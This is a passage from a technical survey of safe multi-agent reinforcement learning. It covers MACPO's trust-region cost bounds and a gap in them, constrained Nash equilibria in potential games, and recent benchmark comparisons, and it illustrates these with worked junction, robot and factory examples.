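A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing numerical values for the assumptions, such as how hard the car in front might brake. Its scope statement lists updating the assumptions as a scenario unfolds, but not revising them as drivers adapt to automated cars over the years.

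## Training a cooperative team under shared safety limits

When one organisation trains all the agents, it can control how they learn as well as how they act, including when each agent updates and how much its policy may change. A safety proof can then account for the other agents' updates instead of assuming there are none.

Taking turns fixes the earlier example, in which both vehicles at the junction raised their entry rates from 0.2 to 0.5 at once and the chance of conflict rose to 0.25. If the first vehicle moves to 0.5 before the second updates, the second measures that rate, calculates that its own can't exceed 0.2, and stays there. The chance of conflict is then exactly 0.10, and the first vehicle gets all the benefit.

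Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. Their algorithm, MACPO, trains teams of neural-network policies that share one reward. Training is centralised, so value estimates may use the full state and every agent's actions, but each agent later acts only on its own observations.

### Trust regions

Suppose a designer has data from a policy $\pi$ and wants to predict how well a new policy $\bar\pi$ would do. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the gain in expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Averaging the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits gives a surrogate, a prediction that needs only the old data. It can be wrong because the new policy will visit other states. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in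 *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a 2015 theorem that limits the error:

$$J(\bar\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)+\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\bar\pi}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]-\frac{4\gamma\max|A_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^{\max}(\pi,\bar\pi).$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which the old policy visits each state. $D^{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For example, changing the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of about 0.02. A trust region is the set of policies within a chosen divergence of the current one.

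### Updating one agent at a time

A team can get worse when all its agents update at once, even if each stays within its own trust region. In Kuba and colleagues' example, two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with a variance of 1, and both receive the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06. Each agent may shift its mean by up to 1. The first moves its mean up to 0.75 because its partner's mean is positive, and the second moves its mean down to −0.75 because its partner's is negative. Either change alone would raise the expected reward, but together they lower it to −0.56. If the second agent waits for the first to update, it moves its mean up to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

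The sequential method uses an identity called the advantage decomposition. For agents numbered in any order,

$$A_\pi(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A_\pi^{h}(s,a^{1},\dots,a^{h-1},a^h).$$

Each term is the gain from agent $h$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it, while the agents after it follow their old policies. In Alatur and colleagues' two-agent game, for instance, the expected reward is 2.75 if both agents choose at random and 4 if both choose action 2, so the joint advantage is 1.25. Agent 1's choice of action 2 contributes 0.25 by raising the expected reward from 2.75 to 3, and agent 2's choice contributes 1 by raising it from 3 to 4.

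In each round, the algorithm puts the agents in a random order. Each agent in turn picks the policy that maximises its own term in the total, minus a penalty for diverging from its old policy, given the new policies of the agents before it. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes both the term and the penalty zero, so no turn can lower the total. If the advantages are exact, the team's expected reward never falls.

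The agents also keep separate networks. Training one network for all agents is common and saves data, but it can prevent them from taking different roles. If two agents receive a reward of 1 only when exactly one of them acts, separate policies can succeed every time, but identical policies with the same observations succeed at most half the time. In Kuba and colleagues' version for larger teams, identical policies succeed at most $2/2^n$ of the time, or about 0.2% for ten agents.

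### Deducting the changes already made

Gu and colleagues add a cost for each agent $i$ that depends on the state and on that agent's own action, with a limit $d_i$. Teammates can affect this cost only by changing which states occur. The surrogate cost $L_i(\bar\pi^i)$ is the average cost advantage of agent $i$'s new actions over the states that the team has been visiting. The central bound is

$$J_c^i(\bar\pi)\ \le\ J_c^i(\pi)+L_i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu_i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

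The last term adds up every agent's policy change, because any of them could lead agent $i$ into costlier states.

Each agent's slack is the gap between its limit and its current cost. An agent's update must fit within its own slack, after deductions for earlier agents' updates in the same round. The new policy's divergence from the old one must also be small enough that no teammate's slack runs out.

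With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is $4\times0.99/0.01^2=39{,}600$. Suppose three agents each start with a slack of 0.1:

| Turn | Divergence | Rise in own surrogate cost | Agent 1's slack | Agent 2's slack | Agent 3's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| Agent 1 | 0.0000010 | 0.03 | 0.0304 | 0.0604 | 0.0604 |
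| Agent 2 | 0.0000005 | 0.02 | 0.0106 | 0.0206 | 0.0406 |

Agent 3 has 0.0406 of its own slack left, but agent 1 has only 0.0106, so agent 3's divergence can't exceed about 0.00000027. After the round, the algorithm evaluates the real costs again and restarts the deductions.

The theorem states that if the first joint policy meets every limit, every later one does too, and the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. The limits apply to expected cost, so a single run may still exceed them.

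### A gap in the cost bound

The published bound fails in some games the theorem is meant to cover. The proof uses the advantage of agent $i$'s own action, but it applies the 2015 theorem to the whole team, which requires the advantage of the *joint* action.

Suppose robot 1 incurs a cost whenever its aisle is blocked, only robot 2 can block the aisle, and robot 1's actions don't affect whether it does. All of robot 1's actions then have a cost advantage of zero, so $L_1$ and $\nu_1$ are both zero. According to the bound, robot 1's cost can't rise, even if robot 2 learns to block the aisle all day.

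The fix is to use joint-action advantages for costs, as the algorithm already does for the reward. The same decomposition then splits the change in robot 1's cost into one contribution per teammate, and robot 2's update must allow for its direct effect on robot 1's limit. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) extends the method to limits on the whole team's cost. Its surrogate cost follows Gu and colleagues' definition, so an auditor should make the same check there.

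### From the theorem to a usable algorithm

Even with the repair, the guaranteed steps are tiny. At a coefficient of 39,600, a slack of 0.1 permits a total divergence of about 0.0000025 for the whole team in one round. If one agent used all of it, that agent could shift an even choice between two actions to probabilities of about 0.501 and 0.499. Raising the first probability to 0.6 would take about 90 rounds, even if the real costs never rose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with a single agent in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and they replaced the penalty with a trust region to allow larger steps.

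The practical version of MACPO makes four changes:

- It limits the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits, because checking every state is intractable. A rare state can therefore change completely. If the team visits a state once in every 1,000 steps, a divergence of 6.5 there adds only 0.0065 to the average. That is enough to turn an even choice between a safe and a dangerous action into near-certainty of the dangerous one.
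- It replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until the sampled data show an improvement within the limits. If it can't find such a step, it takes one that only reduces cost.
- It estimates all advantages with neural networks trained on samples.
- It drops the deductions for teammates' changes. Each agent checks only that its present cost plus its own surrogate cost is within the limit. The reward calculation still includes earlier agents' updates, but the cost check again treats the teammates as fixed.

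Gu and colleagues set the divergence limit at 0.0065 per agent for most of their simulated robots, about 2,600 times the theorem's total for the whole team in the example above. At that setting, the last term of the bound could reach 257 for each agent that changes, well above the highest possible cost of 100 if each step costs at most 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for the practical algorithm. The single-agent formula for average divergence from Achiam and colleagues also doesn't rule out any possible cost here if the largest expected cost advantage is 0.1, as in the earlier example.

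### What the team has to satisfy

The theorem's assumptions are easier to audit when each appears next to the step that depends on it:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| All agents share one reward | An update that is good for one agent can't be bad for another; self-interested agents need a different approach |
| The advantages are exact | Both surrogates and all the coefficients come from them |
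| Each agent's cost depends on the state and its own action | Each agent can work out its surrogate cost separately |
| The first joint policy meets every limit | Otherwise some agents start with negative slack, and no update is allowed |
| Every agent follows the procedure | The deductions include every policy change |

The last assumption fails as soon as one learner is outside the team. Suppose an outside driver raises its entry rate from 0.20 to 0.21 between two of the team's rounds. The divergence is only about 0.0003, but it is multiplied by 39,600, which adds 12 to the bound, or 120 times the slack of 0.1. Even a rise to 0.201 would use up the slack. The team would have no proof that its limits hold, even if it froze all its own policies.

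The actual safety cost may have changed very little, since the bound is so pessimistic, but the designers can't tell this from the theorem. Updating the team's agents one at a time doesn't help, because the outside driver can change its behavior during any of those updates. For the proof to hold, the designers would need a cap on how much the outside driver changes in each round and enough slack to cover that change.

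### The first experiments

In 2021, Gu and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. In one task, a four-legged robot incurred a cost of 1 at each step if it came within 1.8 m of a wall or fell over. In another, two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole without touching marked areas. MACPO's first policies broke the limits and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but its costs soon fell to near zero and stayed there. Three methods that did not account for the limits kept violating them, and one of them earned the highest reward on every task.

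MAPPO-Lagrangian, introduced in the same experiments, is a simpler alternative that penalises each agent's safety cost. It limits the size of updates by clipping. Once an action's probability has moved 20% from its old value in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no additional improvement. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO. Because it takes few gradient steps per update, it could remain over the safety limit early in training. As a Lagrangian method, it may also optimise for the wrong policies when a duality gap exists.

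### Tests in 2026

Later researchers reran both algorithms as baselines, and the results depend heavily on the task. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) used seven tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four of them, a robot had to move without exceeding a speed limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian finished all four with average costs between 1.1 and 2.2. MACPO did about as well on three but finished the fourth at 25.3, slightly over the cost limit.

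In two other tasks, several robots had to reach goals among hazards, and every method exceeded the limit in every evaluation episode. MACPO's average costs were 76 and 59, even though its robots made almost no progress towards their goals. On the first of these tasks, a method with no cost limit had both the lowest cost and the highest reward. The same algorithms look much safer on the speed tasks, possibly because a robot can stay under a speed limit by hardly moving.

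Patel and Truong's own method lets agents post warnings on a shared board when they predict danger. On the speed tasks, its best policies within the cost limit earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Its final average costs were also within the limit, but it had violations in 29% to 45% of evaluation episodes, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) found a similar problem with low costs. On three speed-limit tasks, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had average costs of at most 0.3 after a million steps, but only because their policies had not yet learned to move. The paper's method, CA-MAMBA, earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward and finished under the cost limit of 25, but its cost on one task had reached 83 at an earlier checkpoint.

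CA-MAMBA does most of its training in a learned simulator. The simulator underestimated safety cost in 17 of 18 runs, often by about a third, so any guarantee that relied on it would be too optimistic. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore set the penalty weight on safety cost using real episodes. As in Jeong and colleagues' bound, the long-run average cost then meets the limit if this weight grows more slowly than the number of updates.

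In simulated StarCraft battles, the cost was the number of units the team lost, plus any survivors if it failed to defeat the enemy. No method met a limit of zero after 100,000 steps. With 5 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met it on one map and MACPO on none. Results for a battle between two groups of eight show how much depends on the price:

| Price of cost relative to reward | Average cost | Battles won |
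|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

At the highest price, the agents avoided combat altogether.

### Working out who caused the cost

A shared cost measures how badly a team did, but doesn't identify which agent should change. If three robots push a load into an obstacle and all receive the same penalty, the two that were moving it towards the goal learn to push less, and the team may stop making progress. Remy and colleagues estimated shares of responsibility from human driving. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) calculate these shares from the physics of the task during training.

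The method tracks the worst violation so far in an episode and penalizes the team by the amount it increases. If the load overlaps an obstacle by 0.1 m, then 0.3 m, then 0.2 m, the team penalties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap. The method divides each penalty according to how strongly each robot's action at that moment affects the safety margin over the whole episode. If the sensitivities are 3, 1 and 0, the robots' shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For the team penalty of 0.2, the three robots receive penalties of 0.45, 0.15 and 0, which average 0.2. The weight that training gives to penalties still depends on the team's total, so dividing them this way changes what each robot learns but not the safety limit.

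Zheng and colleagues trained three agents to push a load around circular obstacles, with six training runs per method. An episode was a safe success if the load reached its goal without touching anything:

| Obstacles | No cost limit (MAPPO) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

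Dividing the cost clearly helped with one obstacle, although nearly two thirds of episodes still failed. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian was smaller than the variation between SafeDiSTL's own training runs, and it avoided contact in only 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO never reached the goal in any setting and hit an obstacle in more than 90% of episodes.

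SafeDiSTL did better on two other tasks. In the first, four agents had to stay within communication range while passing through narrow gaps. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9% of episodes, compared with 4.4% for MACPO. In the second, a traffic simulation, all three constrained methods kept congestion in the city centre low, but SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as a system with no congestion limit, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

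The weights measure how much an action matters, not whether it makes things better or worse. A robot that steers the load away from an obstacle can therefore receive as large a share as one that steers the load towards the obstacle. The calculation also needs a differentiable model of the physics, which is hard to obtain when objects collide.

*Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) instead addresses how the penalty *should* be divided among the agents. Its method, LiRA, keeps the shared cost but learns the division that most improves the agents' overall welfare. The largest share may therefore go to an agent that did not cause the violation.

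Another approach breaks the team's limits into limits on pairs of agents. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train one value estimate for the task and one for each type of limit. Every pair uses the same estimates, so the number of learned models doesn't grow with the team. The agents then exchange messages to agree on a joint action. Designers can adjust the penalty for violations after training, but a penalty doesn't rule violations out. The experiments covered up to ten agents.

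### Leaving safety to a fixed controller

Designers who need a stronger guarantee can limit learning to the team's plans and leave final control to a controller that doesn't learn. In Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, a learned policy regularly gives each agent a nearby target position. The fixed controller then moves the agent towards it and removes any part of the motion that would break a distance limit. Under the paper's assumptions about the physics, the limits hold at every step, including during training, however large the policy updates are. After training with three agents and three obstacles, the system worked with up to 21 agents or 21 obstacles and remained almost perfectly safe.

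The controller still depends on what the other agents do. The required gap between two agents includes a braking distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed at which they approach each other and $a$ is their combined deceleration. Guo and colleagues assume that both agents brake, so they set $a$ to twice what one agent can do. If each can brake at 2 m/s² and they approach at 4 m/s, the formula gives 2 m. With an outside vehicle that keeps its speed, the agent would need 4 m.

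## Reaching an equilibrium that respects shared constraints

MACPO's proof requires all agents to share one reward. Vehicles with different owners do not share a reward, and often no joint policy is best for all of them. The usual goal is then an equilibrium that also satisfies the constraints they share.

### Constrained Nash equilibrium

Altman and Shwartz defined constrained Markov games in 2000 and gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist, as Jordan and colleagues recount. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected reward, and call a joint policy feasible if $J_c(\pi)\le d$. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible joint policy $\pi^*$ for which

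$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\le J_i(\pi^*)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } \pi_i \text{ that keeps } (\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*) \text{ feasible}.$$

In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, an agent may still be able to gain up to $\varepsilon$. Papers on static games call the same idea a "generalised Nash equilibrium".

With the earlier junction rewards (1 for crossing alone, −2 for a conflict, 0 for waiting), the first vehicle's expected reward is $p(1-3q)$ and the second's is $q(1-3p)$. Without the limit, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one vehicle always enters and the other always waits. In the third, each vehicle enters with probability 1/3, which breaks the limit.

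The limit also creates new equilibria. If both vehicles enter with probability 0.316, the chance of conflict reaches the limit of 0.10. Either vehicle would earn more by entering more often, but that would exceed the limit. Each earns only 0.016 per episode, whereas a vehicle with priority earns 1. An algorithm that finds a constrained equilibrium may therefore find one with low rewards.

Proving that an equilibrium exists is harder when constraints are coupled. A classical theorem by Rosen (1965) requires the set of feasible joint strategies to be convex, and the junction's set is not. The pairs (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1) are both feasible, but halfway between them the chance of conflict is 0.30, which is above the limit. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, prove existence under conditions that the junction meets. Each agent's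 reward and constraints must be concave in its own strategy, and wherever a limit binds, each agent must be able to ease it by changing its own strategy.

### What a potential function provides

A potential game has a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that satisfies

$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

whenever one agent changes its policy alone. The agents' interests don't have to coincide. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that potential games are equivalent to congestion games, in which agents compete for resources such as roads. At the junction, $\Phi=p+q-3pq$.

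If agents change policies one at a time, and only when they gain, $\Phi$ rises with every change. The joint policy therefore never returns to an earlier one, which rules out cycles like Shapley's. Each agent's own gradient is its part of the gradient of $\Phi$, so if all agents take small gradient steps together, they climb $\Phi$ as a single controller would, without needing to know $\Phi$.

Alatur and colleagues prove that, under a shared limit, the feasible joint policy with the highest $\Phi$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium. Any feasible change that benefited an agent would also raise $\Phi$, so no such change exists at the maximum. But finding this policy directly becomes intractable as the number of agents grows, and replacing the limit with a weighted penalty can fail because of the duality gap. The methods below therefore aim for any constrained equilibrium, not necessarily the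 one with the highest $\Phi$.

### Changing one agent at a time

CA-CMPG, the algorithm that Alatur and colleagues propose, starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent calculates the best feasible change to its own policy, assuming the others keep theirs. This makes each agent's problem an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. Only the agent with the largest gain then changes its policy.

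At the junction, starting from entry rates of 0.2, the two vehicles have equal gains in the first round. If the tie goes to the first vehicle, the algorithm needs three changes:

| Change | $p$ | $q$ | Chance of conflict | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| First vehicle enters as often as the limit allows | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Second vehicle finds entering too costly | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
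| First vehicle always enters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm stops when no agent's calculated gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. If there are $n$ agents and each earns between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, $\Phi$ can rise by at most $nH$ in total. Each round adds more than $\varepsilon/2$, so the algorithm reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. For two agents, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 400 rounds.

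This works only if every intermediate policy is strictly within the constraints. Alatur and colleagues warn that if an agent's calculation allowed even a small violation, the agents could get stuck at a joint policy that violates the constraints and isn't an equilibrium.

The agents also need a feasible policy to start from. If there is only one constraint, designers can find such a policy by treating the team as a single agent that only minimises the constrained quantity. That agent always has an optimal policy without randomness, which can be split into one policy per member. With general shared constraints, the search can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

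When the agents don't know the transition probabilities, the number of samples they need depends on how they collect data. If they can query a simulator at any state and action, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ and $H^8$. If they have to explore the real environment safely, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$ and $H^{10}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 32 times as much data instead of 8 times. Safe exploration also requires that each agent can always find a policy that meets the limit with a margin, whatever feasible policies the others are using.

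Alatur and colleagues tested the version with known transitions on a 4 × 4 grid, where two agents had to reach a target while keeping the expected cost of collisions at or below 0.1. Across 20 runs, the cost rose from zero to about 0.1, and what each agent could gain by changing its own policy fell to zero. Under one solution of the Lagrangian dual for the same problem, the agents collided every time.

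### Updating all agents at once

Competing electricity producers are unlikely to keep their policies fixed while a rival learns. Jordan and colleagues (2024) designed the iProxCMPG algorithm for such cases, and it lets all agents update their policies at the same time. Each agent sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and a cost that is the same for everyone, but not the other agents' actions.

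The algorithm replaces one hard problem with a series of easier ones. Starting from the current joint policy $\pi^{(t)}$, the agents look for the policy that maximises

$$\Phi(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert\pi-\pi^{(t)}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert\pi-\pi^{(t)}\rVert^2+\beta\le d.$$

The squared distance discourages large moves and, for a small enough $\eta$, gives the problem a single peak. It also makes the limit stricter for policies further from the current one, and $\beta$ adds a fixed safety margin.

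To solve each of these problems, every agent checks whether the estimated shared cost is within the tightened limit plus a tolerance that shrinks over time. If it is, the agent takes a step that raises its own reward. Otherwise it takes a step that reduces the shared cost. Both steps include a pull back towards $\pi^{(t)}$. The shared cost is essential because all the agents use it to decide when to switch.

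These inner steps can break the limit. Suppose each vehicle enters with probability 0.3, so the chance of conflict is 0.09. If we ignore the pull and the margin, a reward step of size 0.2 raises both probabilities to 0.32 and the chance of conflict to 0.102. A cost step then lowers both probabilities to 0.256 and the chance of conflict to 0.066. The agents have to play these intermediate policies to collect data, so they exceed the limit in real episodes.

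The agents need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps with exact gradients, or $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples with sampled data. The theorem guarantees only that *some* joint policy reached during learning is an approximate equilibrium, and with sampled data it guarantees this only in expectation. Identifying that policy would require checking how much each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs fixed, which brings back some of the coordination that the method was meant to avoid.

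The proof also requires a starting point that meets the limit with room to spare, and each of the easier problems must have a solution that meets its limit by at least a fixed margin. All agents must run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge may count as implicit coordination. The agents must also draw the same random number when they choose which inner step to keep.

In one simulation, two, four or eight factories chose between clean production at low volume and dirty production at high volume. A tax discouraged pollution, and a shared constraint required a minimum total output. The factories' policies converged and approximately met the output requirement.

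### Keeping every joint policy feasible

Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid violations during learning by adding a log barrier to each agent's objective. For a single cost limit, agent $i$ follows the gradient of

$$J_i(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so its gradient pushes the agents away from the limit more strongly the closer they get. Because every agent adds the same term, the game still has a potential function, which is $\Phi$ plus the barrier. When the agents update simultaneously, they all ascend this function.

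Even with a barrier, a large step could jump over the limit, so the agents shorten their steps as the slack shrinks, and each round leaves at least half of the slack it started with. They all observe the same slack, so they can work out the same step size without communicating if they know the number of agents and how steep and how curved the functions can be.

When $\eta=0.01$, two vehicles that start at exactly the same rate of 0.2 and take small steps settle at about 0.284, where the chance of conflict is 0.081. Either vehicle could still gain by raising its rate until the limit binds, but only by 0.01, the same as $\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ would bring them closer to an exact equilibrium and to the limit.

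The number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for similar games without shared constraints, because steps near the limit must be small. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is a million rounds, up to a constant factor, compared with a hundred million steps for the proximal method.

This result covers a narrower class of problems. Each agent makes a single choice, its reward and constraints must be concave in that choice, and gradients must be exact. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave Markov games and noisy feedback to future work. With noisy feedback, an agent may overestimate the slack in the constraints and take a step large enough to violate them. In their noise-free simulations, five users of a network stayed within both of its capacity limits throughout.

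| | CA-CMPG | iProxCMPG | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games covered | Markov potential games | Markov potential games with a common cost | Single-choice potential games |
| Who updates | One agent per round | All at once | All at once |
| What each agent needs | Its own rewards, the costs, a model or samples, and a coordinator for turns | The shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost | Gradients of its own reward, and the values and gradients of all shared constraints |
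| Work with exact information | $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, each with $n$ single-agent problems | Order $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps | Order $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds |
| Samples | Order $1/\varepsilon^3$ with a simulator, $1/\varepsilon^5$ with safe exploration | Order $1/\varepsilon^7$ | No result |
| Limit during learning | Kept, with a safe exploration method | May be broken | Kept in every round |
| Which policy is the approximate equilibrium | The last | At least one along the way | At least one along the way |

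In the table, "kept" refers to expected cost, not to individual runs.

### Games without a potential function

In zero-sum games, the agents have no common function to maximise. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study two opponents who share a budget. If both use the paper's algorithm for $T$ episodes, regret relative to the constrained equilibrium and total constraint violation both grow at most as $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. Cutting the bound on average violation per episode tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many episodes. When spending goes over budget, the algorithm penalises both players, whichever caused the excess.

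This guarantee holds only on average. The theorem also assumes that neither player's actions affect the other's state and that the shared constraint limits the sum of two separate costs. It could cover two companies that draw on the same fuel supply, but not a collision limit such as $pq\le0.10$, which depends on the product of the players' choices.

Agents can reach more joint behaviours if a referee coordinates them. In a correlated equilibrium, the referee draws a joint action and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. The coin toss that closes the duality gap in Alatur and colleagues' two-agent example is one such draw. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* proved convergence to a small neighbourhood of the correlated equilibria of a game with penalised rewards. Chen and colleagues (2022) later extended correlated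 equilibria to general constrained Markov games and gave a primal-dual algorithm for learning them.

Shared constraints change which recommendations agents will accept. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, show that a distribution can be a correlated equilibrium under a shared constraint without being one in the original game. At the junction, if a referee independently tells each vehicle to enter with probability 0.316 and otherwise to wait, neither can gain by disobeying in a way that satisfies the constraint. Without the constraint, both would ignore an instruction to wait.

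Another class of games has interactions weak enough that learning settles without a potential function. If $M(a)$ lists the gradient of each agent's cost with respect to its own action, the game is strongly monotone when, for some $\nu>0$,

$$\langle M(a)-M(b),\,a-b\rangle\ge\nu\lVert a-b\rVert^2$$

for all joint actions $a$ and $b$. The spiralling game $f=xy$ just misses this condition, because the left-hand side is always zero.

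*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves that agents can learn an equilibrium in strongly monotone games with linear shared constraints, such as a cap on total energy use. Each agent sees only its own cost and how far the joint action is from the limits. It tries slightly random actions and infers from the results which way to move. The expected squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks almost as fast as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ rounds, or $t^{-1/2}$ if agents can measure twice per round. Reducing this distance tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

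The agents converge to the equilibrium at which all of them face the same penalty rate for using up the shared limit, so they must keep identical copies of that rate or receive it from a coordinator. Since the penalty only discourages violations, the agents may exceed the limit while they learn.

### Cooperative teams with a limit at every step

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, return to teams that share one reward but set a stricter requirement, that the team never visit an unsafe state. Each agent has a safety policy for keeping the team as far from danger as possible and a task policy for earning reward. The states from which the safety policies can keep the team safe forever form a safe region. Inside that region, the agents follow their task policies, using only joint actions that keep the team there.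 Outside it, they follow their safety policies.

The method updates both kinds of policy one agent at a time, so with six agents and ten actions each, a round involves checking 60 options per state instead of a million. For finite problems with a known model, Li and Azizan prove that the safe region never shrinks and that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium.

At such an equilibrium, no agent can improve the result alone, but two agents might improve it together. If both agents in Alatur and colleagues' example start with action 1 and there is no cost limit, neither will switch, because a mismatch earns 2 instead of 3, even though switching together would earn 4. For the same reason, the safe region may leave out states that the team could handle if several agents changed at once.

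The masks in a contract rule out unsafe combinations of actions in advance, whereas Li and Azizan's agents avoid them by updating in sequence.

MADAC, the deep-learning version, estimates the safe region with neural networks and replaces the strict rule on actions with a penalty. Li and Azizan report higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on robot benchmarks, but the convergence proof doesn't cover these approximations.

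### Harm outside the constraint

An equilibrium need only satisfy the constraints that the designers specified. Giving the first vehicle at the junction permanent priority ends conflicts between vehicles, but that vehicle now enters every time, even when a pedestrian is crossing its path. If each entry carries the same risk to the pedestrian, the overall risk is five times what it was at an entry rate of 0.2, and neither vehicle has a reason to reduce it.

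A shared constraint can even increase harm to outsiders. In Jordan and colleagues' factory simulation, the minimum output limits how often the factories can choose clean production. No constraint limits the pollution that reaches people living nearby, so only the pollution tax protects them. Designers could add a shared limit on these people's exposure, which the method could handle with small changes, but the two constraints might be impossible to satisfy together.

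### When breaking the limit pays

In a constrained equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own behavior within the shared limit, but an agent may still gain by breaking the limit. At the junction equilibrium where both rates are 0.316, the first vehicle can raise its reward from 0.016 to 0.051 by always entering. The chance of conflict then rises from 0.10 to 0.316, even though the second vehicle hasn't changed its rate.

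Agents with identical rewards can also have an incentive to violate a shared constraint. In an example from Alatur and colleagues, the best feasible policy has a shared reward of 3.09 and a cost of 0.50. If one agent switches to always choosing action 2, the reward rises to 3.41, but the cost rises to 0.71, which is above the limit.

Sometimes the other agents can't correct one agent's violation of a shared constraint. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's network, one link has a capacity of 2.7 units, so a single user who sends 3 units over it exceeds the capacity even when everyone else sends nothing.

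An auditor can test for this weakness by removing the limit and checking whether the joint policy is still an equilibrium. At the junction, a policy that gives one vehicle priority passes, because the other would lose 2 by entering. A policy in which each vehicle enters with probability 0.316 fails, so the designers need a shield or an outside penalty to stop either vehicle from entering more often.

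## Guarantees when the others change slowly

Designers can't install a shield in a stranger's car, but they may know that its behavior changes only gradually. Several theorems give guarantees when change is limited in this way, and these guarantees usually hold on average.

### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

When other agents learn, one agent's rewards $r_k$, costs $c_k$ and transitions $P_k$ depend on the episode $k$. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, add up all the changes over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps:

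$$B=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\max|r_{k+1,h}-r_{k,h}|+\max|c_{k+1,h}-c_{k,h}|+\max\lVert P_{k+1,h}-P_{k,h}\rVert_1\Big).$$

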